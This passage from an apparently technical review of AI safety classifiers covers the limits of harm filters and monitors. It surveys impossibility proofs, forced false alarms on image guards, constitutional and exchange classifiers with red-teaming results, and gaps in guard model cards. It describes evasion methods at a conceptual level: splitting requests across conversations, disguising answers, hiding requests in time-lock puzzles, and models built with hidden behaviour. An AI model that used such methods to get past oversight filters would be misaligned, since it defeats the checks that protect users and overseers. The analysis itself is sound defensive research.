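Layers of protection can also fail together, as the guards in MOOD's ensembles tended to. Karne tested 21 pairs of monitors, drawn from guards and methods that read Gemma's activations, and 15 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the best single monitor missed 153, while all seven monitors combined missed 184 at the same 1% false positive rate. Every guard also caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered, which most needed filtering, than of those it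 refused.

### Forcing false alarms

An attacker can also make a classifier flag harmless content. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described using this to block other people's legitimate requests. Later that year, Chi and colleagues mentioned that attackers could cause such false flags but did not think this would be a useful goal.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied the attack on guards that read images. In their scenario, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of ordinary pictures and posts them online. When someone else downloads one and uses it in a harmless request, the guard rejects the request. The attacker doesn't know what that person will ask, so the changes have to work with many different prompts.

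At the larger of two limits on pixel changes, four guards flagged 76% to 86% of harmless requests containing the altered images. Compressing or blurring the images reduced the attack's success against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to between 61% and 71%. The attack required access to the guard's weights, and images made for one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. An operator with a private guard is therefore much safer from this attack than one using an unmodified public guard.

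Shi and colleagues report that the guards flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this figure follows from the experiment's design, which selected images that a guard had passed and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm. The figure is not evidence that guards rarely block harmless requests in normal use.

Forced false alarms can lead to more missed harm if frustrated users or operators turn the guard off or raise its threshold. If a service bans people after a few flags, an attacker can also get innocent users banned by spreading images altered to trigger the guard, without contacting the service.

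## Arguments that no filter can be complete

No number of successful tests can prove that a filter catches all harmful text. Some researchers have looked for proofs that every filter must miss some. A filter that blocks everything misses nothing, so these proofs concern filters that must also let harmless text through.

### Undecidable harm

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give several arguments. One concerns outputs that contain computer programs:

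1. A language model can write any program.
2. Whether a program is permitted depends on what it does when it runs, not on how its code looks.
3. The policy permits some behaviours and forbids others.
4. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind.

The argument that no filter can judge every program correctly relies in part on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and deletes the user's files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is destructive only if Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists, is false. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so a filter that always judged such programs correctly could settle open problems in mathematics.

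A cautious filter would block the program, but such caution can also block permitted outputs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. These could still be a negligible share of real traffic, and Amer and colleagues stress that their proof does not set a minimum above zero for the average error rate.

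Real outputs also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. A list of correct verdicts therefore exists in principle, although nobody could compile it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, and that they have shown undecidability only for programs. They cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

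An alternative for programs is a monitor that watches the program run and can stop each action, so it does not have to predict what the program will do. It can block a deletion when the program attempts it, and Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly. It can't do this for written instructions that a person carries out away from the computer.

### Disguised and divided outputs

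Glukhov and colleagues have a separate proof for outputs of limited length. It assumes that if a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can decode. It also assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and that the filter can't determine which encodings the user can reverse. For any otherwise permitted text, some encoding turns a forbidden text into it, so the filter has to block it because it might be encoded forbidden content. The filter must therefore permit every text or block every text.

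The proof's weak point is that it allows "any encoding". An encoding that turns ten pages of instructions into "Good morning" must itself contain the instructions, so a user who can reverse it already has them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need an encoding that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Simple encodings of that kind usually produce text that looks encoded, which a filter can refuse, though this would also block some legitimate uses. The proof also covers only filters that read the output alone, not exchange classifiers, which could see the user's request for the encoding.

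Glukhov and colleagues' last argument, which applies however the filter judges a text, is that permitted parts can be combined into a forbidden whole. Malware, for example, may be made of functions that ordinary software also uses. If a user requests the parts in separate conversations and the filter checks each conversation alone, none of them contains anything the filter should block. Even a filter that permits only two different replies lets a user extract any text one bit at a time.

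This attack requires a user who knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output only single letters. It could spell out any forbidden text, but a user who knows which letters to request already knows the text. The danger therefore depends on how much of the expertise lies in the parts rather than in their assembly, though the model might also supply the assembly plan. In the extreme case, where each request yields one bit, the attack is also slow. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, takes 16,000 requests. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

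### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter usually does far less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for at least some models, an attacker can exploit this difference.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. This is equivalent to raising r to the power 2^t and taking the remainder. The creator chose n as the product of two secret primes, p and q, and can therefore replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, squaring the number 2 ten times with n = 55 means raising 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can use the power 24 instead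 and get the same remainder, 16. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that a solver without the primes must do the squarings one after another.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the solution to a puzzle that can't be solved quickly. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker gives these bits to a program that normally uses random bits to choose each next word of an ordinary prompt, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can barely do better than guessing which prompts contain one.

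Ball and colleagues prove four results about detecting harmful text. In the table, "any practical filter" means any filter whose running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter reads | Cryptographic assumption | What else the proof needs | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Time-lock puzzles are secure | A model built to find and solve hidden puzzles | Filters much faster than the model |
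| Prompt | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | Any practical filter |
| Prompt | Public-key encryption is secure | A model with a private key, whose public key the attacker knows | Any practical filter |
| Prompt and output | Time-lock puzzles are secure | A model built to hide messages in its outputs, and a definition of harm that counts those messages | Any practical filter, even one slower than the model |

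All four proofs also require that there be many possible innocent texts to hide among.

Each result shows that filtering fails for some possible model, not for every model. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack that stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The precedent is a reason for caution, but it is little help in estimating how likely such a model is. The results seem most relevant to an operator whose model comes from a supplier it doesn't trust, since the supplier could build in the hidden behaviour. A weaker version of the problem already exists in the encodings that defeated Llama Guard in Bassani and Sanchez's tests.

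The results for prompts also do not rule out a filter on outputs. In the main construction, the model answers the hidden request as it would have answered the open one, so an output filter receives the harmful answer in plain text. The fourth result does cover output filters, but only by changing what counts as harm. An output is harmful in this case because it contains a message locked in a puzzle that takes exponential time to solve, so no reader could extract the message either. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle could be easier, but the proof would then cover only correspondingly fast filters. They also say that output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore has little bearing on instructions that a person can read and follow, and is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan.

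The proofs do not cover filters with access to the model's internals. An activation probe, for example, could in principle detect the decrypted request. The results for time-lock puzzles also do not rule out a prompt filter as powerful as the model. But using a low-compute filter to decide which prompts to forward to a powerful one, as Cunningham and colleagues do, would not help against these prompts, because nothing in them would cause the first filter to forward them.

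*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tests for a similar limit in existing models. As the filters were given more computation, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a computational limit, because the filters relied largely on keywords and other simple rules, and the study also used keywords to label outputs as harmful. The plateau could therefore reflect the word lists.

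### Holes in a classifier's representation space

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues examined particular classifiers rather than filters in general. They tried to prove that a classifier flags everything in a region of its representation space, the space of possible activations just before the verdict. If the proof fails, the region contains a hole, a point that the classifier would pass.

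The classifiers end in a simple step. They multiply each of the d final activations x_i by a weight w_i, add the results and a constant b, and convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score. To define a harmful region, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them closely. If activation i ranges from l_i to u_i inside the box, the lowest possible sum is

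z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

If even this sum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Suppose there are two activations with weights 1 and 2, b is 0, and the classifier flags sums above 4. Four harmful prompts lie at (1, 2), (7, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3). Their sums are 5, 11, 6 and 10, so the classifier flags all four. But the box around them has a corner at (1, 1), where the sum is 3, so the classifier would not flag that point. With thousands of activations, the worst corner sets each one to the end of its range that lowers the sum most, and that combination may be very unlike any real text.

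Kezins and colleagues trained and tested three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they tried one large box and several smaller ones, at two thresholds, and found holes every time. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. The table compares that share with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. The lower threshold is the highest that catches all the harmful test prompts, and for Llama the two thresholds are the same.

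| Classifier and threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of fitted distribution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, lower | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, standard | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, lower | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT reaches 100% only at a threshold where it also flags 59 of the 100 harmless prompts. The fitted distributions don't seem to match real text well either, since the Llama classifier caught every harmful test prompt but only 80% of its fitted distribution.

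A hole is also not necessarily harmful. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of held-out harmful prompts, with a precision of 56%. If precision is defined in the usual way, about 65 of the 100 harmless prompts were also in the box, and the classifier should pass those.

Kezins and colleagues could not turn the holes they found into prompts, and they call this fundamentally impossible, which is too strong a claim for points that come from real text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts give a language model different activations, and they recover the exact text from those activations. But recovery can require more information than Kezins and colleagues had. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses a list of activations for every token, while a hole is a single list for the whole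 text.

Most points in a box do not correspond to any text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, explain that the possible prompts correspond to isolated points. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that usually only a tiny fraction of a verified region corresponds to valid sentences. The worst corner of a box therefore almost certainly matches no prompt exactly. But an attacker only needs some harmful text that lands on the wrong side of the threshold, and the proof does not show whether such text exists near the corner.

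At least one of the boxes in this study did contain a hole, meaning a point that the classifier scores as safe. Kezins and colleagues checked the texts they had used to draw the boxes and found known harmful ones that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. These are real misses, but an ordinary test was enough to find them. Any box that encloses a missed text must contain a hole, so proving that holes exist added little to a count of the misses. A proof that a box had no holes would have been more informative, though it would have covered only the classifier's final step and toxic content like the 10,000 examples. Harmful text of another kind could produce activations outside the box.

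### Impossibility and cost

A common and correct reply to these arguments is that a worst-case proof doesn't settle how hard evasion is in practice. A filter that someone can evade in five minutes and one that takes a skilled team a year to evade are both incomplete. But this reply doesn't show that any particular filter is hard to evade. The proofs do rule out a promise that a system will never produce any forbidden content. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and adversary.

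The practical question is how much time and skill a given kind of attacker needs to get usable harmful content past the deployed system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the time users would have to spend looking for ways past the safeguards and the effort that people who want to cause harm are willing to make. It then compares this risk with the risk if the assistant did not exist.

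Suppose 1,000 people want the same forbidden instructions. 300 of them would spend at least an hour trying to get them, and 20 of those would spend at least 40 hours. A filter that takes an hour to evade stops 700 people, while one that takes 40 hours stops 980. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak that works in minutes, the second filter stops no more than 700. The time it takes to find a bypass therefore has to be considered separately from the time it takes to reuse one.

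Recall on a fixed test set doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a filter. An adaptive test can, if the testers record their hours, their expertise, the access they had and whether the content they obtained was usable. Even then, the best attacker may need less time than the fastest tester did.

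## Training classifiers against rewritten attacks

A developer can try to slow evasion by training a classifier on rewritten harmful text. Unlike an OOD detector, such a classifier learns from examples of attacks, so much of its value depends on whether it also flags rewrites its developer didn't think of. Anthropic has published detailed tests of this approach on its constitutional classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

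### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They built it in four steps:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with producing the most tightly controlled chemicals and permits school chemistry. It also lists forging an ID as "harmless", because the classifier is meant to detect only one kind of harm.
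2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed accidental refusals.
3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined such changes.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to the training data.

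This procedure avoids some of the shortcuts found by Fomin and by Feng and colleagues. The same model writes both the harmful and harmless examples, so their style is less predictive of the label, and no refusals remain for the classifier to treat as a sign of safety. But the added pool contains only harmless text, so the classifier could still learn to treat that pool's style as a sign of safety.

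The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one. Adding examples from it improved attack detection by over 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. This is probably because training on harmless chemistry makes the classifier give it lower scores, which lets the developer lower the threshold.

The input classifier also flags any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the code is for. The output classifier scores the answer at every token, although each training label applies to a whole answer. If z_t is the raw score at token t and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, training uses the prediction

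p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max_(s ≤ t) σ(z_s).

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token's own score contributes to learning, and rises to 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At that point only the highest score so far counts, so if the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.7. Using the highest score matches real use, because the software can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. In a test on 10,000 attack outputs, the classifier stopped 117 too late, after they had revealed harmful content.

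### Tests of the first generation

For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined text transformations with published attacks and attacks from their own testing, and applied them to ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own failed to block 86% of the attempts. Adding classifiers reduced that to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's February 2025 post about the work. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant.

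The 4.4% figure may be slightly too low, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. The attempts also all come from only ten questions, so they are not independent.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested a stricter prototype with human attackers. They offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

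In a public demo in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over seven days trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. The demo's classifiers were less strict than the prototype's, which may explain the different result, though the demo also told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

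### Exchange classifiers

Further testing at Anthropic found two weaknesses in separate input and output classifiers. Some attacks spread a forbidden request through a longer harmless text, and the input classifier allowed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without seeing the request, which the output classifier did not receive.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which needed no special training. They kept running their standard input classifier on the exchange as the model wrote its answer. A hidden request often becomes visible then, because the model has to put its pieces together to respond.

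Disguising an attack also hurts the attacker, because it makes the model's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Cascades and combined probes

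Suppose a full exchange classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much and passes 10% of traffic to the second stage, for a total of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Their final system replaces the first classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute, and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, in line with the eightfold saving they report.

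They also report a 40-fold saving relative to their first exchange classifier, which includes gains from newer models and better engineering. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the separate input and output classifiers. According to Anthropic's January 2026 summary, the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Training the probe raises a problem, because a conversation labelled harmful may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

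w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the smoothed score at token t and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose a harmful conversation scores −2 at its harmless opening and 2 later on. With τ = 1, the later token gets 98% of the weight, so a low score for the opening is hardly penalised. In a harmless conversation, a falsely high score gets most of the weight, and training pushes it down.

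The second stage of the final system combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the total is 0.75. With a threshold of 0, the system blocks a conversation that the classifier alone would have passed. Combining scores helps most when the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone. The training data included no attempts by the people who made these attacks, but the attacks were fixed, so the attackers could not adapt to the combined system.

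The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A model's activations may be harder to manipulate than its output, as Anthropic argues, but earlier research has shown that attackers can also evade monitors that read activations.

### Reading the red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

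| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

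An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system exposed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. According to the paper's abstract, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. According to the main text, none got answers to all eight with even half that detail.

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable about one time in four. For the final system, the probability is about one in seven. These calculations assume that discoveries are independent, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, so the campaigns are not strictly comparable.

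An automated grader checks each answer for key facts that unguarded models usually give. In the prototype trial, some participants scored well with very long answers or by changing the question to a milder one, so the score can overstate the harm. The score can also understate the harm, because an answer with 40% of the facts fails but might contain the one fact someone needed.

The choice of questions also affects whether any attack counts as universal. In the prototype trial, the easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A universal attack has to work on every question, so a single resistant question can prevent any attack from qualifying.

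The word "universal" doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* uses it for a technique that works reliably whatever the prompt. Sharma and colleagues require the technique to work on the vast majority of questions in a domain, and Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that a majority is enough. By that last definition, the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system was arguably a universal jailbreak, since it worked on at least six of eight questions.

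Sharma and colleagues explain why a partial bypass could be much less dangerous than a full one. They imagine a process in which every step must succeed, and a step succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best attacker answered six of ten questions in full, so they assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The average success rate is then 77% per step. Compared with having full instructions at every step, the chance of completing the process falls from 60% to 7% over ten steps, and from about 8% to 0.0002% over 50 steps.

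Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a mistake. Someone who can ask again, or look up the missing steps elsewhere, would do much better. If the blocked steps are already in textbooks, the classifier adds little protection.

A paid public trial also doesn't represent the most capable attackers. Experts working outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

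### A prompted classifier against a trained guard

Outside researchers can't inspect the parts of Anthropic's system, so a team from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute built an open one. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed input and output classifiers around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They compared several guard models with general models given only instructions and a few worked examples.

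The best classifier was a prompted version of Google's Gemma 2, which outperformed ShieldGemma, a model Google had fine-tuned from Gemma 2 for safety classification. On ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, a pipeline using the prompted classifier reduced the success rate of three published attacks to zero. But an attack designed for layered defences got past the same pipeline on 71% of those requests.

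The zero also depended on setting every pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate that McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge is too high for most uses. They also gave output classifiers only the response, even when a guard was designed to read the request too, which may have put some guards at a disadvantage.

Sharma and colleagues found the reverse. Their classifiers, fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 32 examples in its prompt. The training data may explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues trained on rewritten examples of the one kind of harm they tested, whereas ShieldGemma is a broader safety classifier. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an improvement over a well-prompted general model.

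McKenzie and colleagues recommend that refusals look the same whichever part of the system produced them, and that developers keep their classifiers and any closely related ones private. Both measures limit what an attacker can learn.

### Whether known rewrites prepare a classifier for new ones

Several static tests suggest that classifiers trained on rewritten attacks also detect unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training rewrites. Training on more kinds of rewrite generally improved detection, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. It is unclear how much of the 4.4% result comes from unfamiliar attacks, because the paper describes the test attempts as held out, but Anthropic's post mentions 10,000 prompts, more than the 5,681 set aside.

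The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones, but this is weak evidence that they generalise. The held-out attacks changed the requests, but the answers may still have resembled those in training. These attacks also tended to make the model write worse answers, which may have been easier to flag.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used a cleaner design, training a detector on three families of attack and testing it on a fourth. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. But all four families try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, so they may share cues that other attacks lack. Each test had only about 1,000 harmless items, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. That is six times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses.

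*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts parts of the language model instead of adding a separate classifier. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The defence generalised to new rewrites, apparently without needing rewritten attacks in its training data.

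Results against adaptive attackers are less encouraging. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on many known styles of jailbreak, and people still evaded them by splitting requests and disguising answers. IBM's Granite Guardian models resisted a published attack template but not a reworded version of it. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on successful attacks, the protection didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deployed biology classifier stopped nearly all attempts with most of the attacks tested, but one attack evaded it at least 92% of the time with little loss of the model's capability.

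That last test used only 25 prompts, but the gap between attacks is too large for the small sample to explain. Training on known rewrites therefore seems to protect well against new attacks that resemble old ones, but poorly against an attacker who searches for what the classifier misses. It can make that search take longer. It also gives the developer a way to add each new attack to the training data, but only after someone has noticed the attack.

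### The price in false alarms

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. This overstates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals estimated from about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all production traffic that the final system flagged over a month. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The two-stage cascade had a lower refusal rate than the final system.

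The classifiers also affect people who work near the forbidden subject more than averages over all traffic show. In a sample of harmless chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the 2025 classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

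Adding harmless training examples that are close to the forbidden subject can help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier trained on about 1.26 million synthetic prompts, of which 47.9% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic and 35% are harmful. Its developers apply adversarial rewriting to both kinds, so a disguise alone should not predict the label. Sharma and colleagues, however, left out some computer-generated "harmless" prompts because they resembled forbidden content so closely that they made the labels unreliable.

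The other remedy for false alarms is to block less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. After a change of that size, a developer has to repeat the adversarial tests, because attacks that failed against the stricter settings may now succeed.

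## What model cards and system cards report

A model card is a developer's published account of a model, including its intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is a similar account of a deployed product, including the safeguards around its main model. Anyone choosing a guard relies heavily on these documents, because usually only the developer knows what was in the training data.

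Four model cards from Meta differ widely in what they disclose. *Llama Guard 3 8B* and *Llama Guard 4 12B* cover classifiers that judge whether prompts and replies are harmful. *Prompt Guard 86M* and its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, cover smaller classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table compares these cards with the report that OpenAI published on its own guard, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

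| Guard | Test data | Out-of-distribution test | Adaptive test | Main scores | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta's internal test set | Public set XSTest, no figures given | None | English replies: 93.1% recall, 4.0% false positives | Some categories need current facts |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta's in-house test set | Not stated | None | English: 69% recall, 11% false positives. Seven other languages: 43% and 3% | Some categories need current facts; few tests with many images |
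| Prompt Guard | Unseen items from the training datasets, plus three outside sets | Yes | None | Recall between 99.9% and 71.4%, depending on the set | Works best after tuning to each application |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Private benchmark | Yes | None | 97.5% recall at 1% false positives | Works best after tuning to each application |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Internal test set and two public sets | Not stated | None for classification | 46.3% accuracy on several policies at once; F1 of 82.9% and 79.3% on the public sets | Slow; dedicated classifiers can do better |

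### One guard on two of Meta's test sets

Llama Guard 4 misses about three in ten harmful replies in English and more than half of those in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta averaged the two recall figures differently, the English one over 13 categories of harm and the other over the seven languages.

The guard's false positive rate is also lower in other languages, so the gap may arise because it flags non-English text less readily rather than because it is worse at recognising harm in those languages. A lower threshold would fix part of the first problem. An AUC for each group of languages would help to separate the two explanations, but the card doesn't report any.

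The card also lists the differences between Llama Guard 4's scores and Llama Guard 3's on the same test. Subtracting these from Llama Guard 4's scores gives Llama Guard 3 a recall of about 65% and a false positive rate of about 14% on English replies. Llama Guard 3's own card lists a recall of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 4.0%. Llama Guard 3 therefore misses about 7% of harmful English replies on one of Meta's test sets and about 35% on another.

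The two cards print the same definitions for all 13 categories, so a change in the written policy isn't the cause. A change in the share of harmful examples can't explain the drop in recall either, since recall doesn't depend on that share. The published scores imply that about 43% of the older English set was harmful and very roughly 15% of the newer one. That change alone would lower Llama Guard 3's F1 from 94% to about 86%, but its F1 on the newer set was only about 53%.

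The newer test set may contain harder texts, or its labellers may have applied the definitions differently. The scores may also have been averaged differently. Suppose a guard catches 97% of 900 items in one category and 33% of 100 items in another. Its recall is about 91% averaged over all items, but 65% averaged over the two categories. Meta weighted the categories equally for Llama Guard 4 and doesn't state how it averaged the older scores.

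A reader can't choose between these explanations without a description of the newer test set. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reprints much of Meta's card, lists both the collection method and the labelling method for the test data as "Undisclosed".

Some limits appear only outside the model card. In its developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 does not support images made by generative AI and that any text sent with an image should be in English. A developer who reads only the card could deploy the model on inputs Meta advises against.

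### Prompt Guard's measured drop

The first Prompt Guard model card, from 2024, has the clearest measurement of how unfamiliar text affects a guard model, because Meta reported results on familiar and unfamiliar data side by side.

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the training datasets | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections from the training datasets | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
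| Jailbreaks from another dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| The same outside jailbreaks in several languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Injections hidden in documents, from another dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

The miss rate for injections rose from 0.5% to 28.6% at almost the same false positive rate. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase, because Meta picked challenging examples for the outside set.

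For jailbreaks, recall fell by only 2.4 points on the outside dataset, but the guard flagged nearly ten times as many harmless prompts. Meta advises developers who can't accept that many false alarms to raise the threshold or to fine-tune the guard on their own data. Raising the threshold also lowers recall, but the card doesn't report by how much.

The Prompt Guard 2 card shows how large that loss can be. Meta built a private benchmark from datasets it had not used in training, then compared guards at thresholds that flagged 1% of the benchmark's harmless English prompts. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks, although its AUC was 0.987.

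An AUC that high is compatible with even lower recall, so it can be almost useless to an operator with a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose 1.3% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack. The AUC is 0.987, because a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts has to be above every attack's score, so recall is zero.

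Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% at the same false positive rate, and a version with about a quarter as many parameters caught 88.7%. Meta credits a new training objective that penalises extreme confidence about harmless training prompts. It also lists larger training datasets among the improvements, but the card has no experiment that separates their effects.

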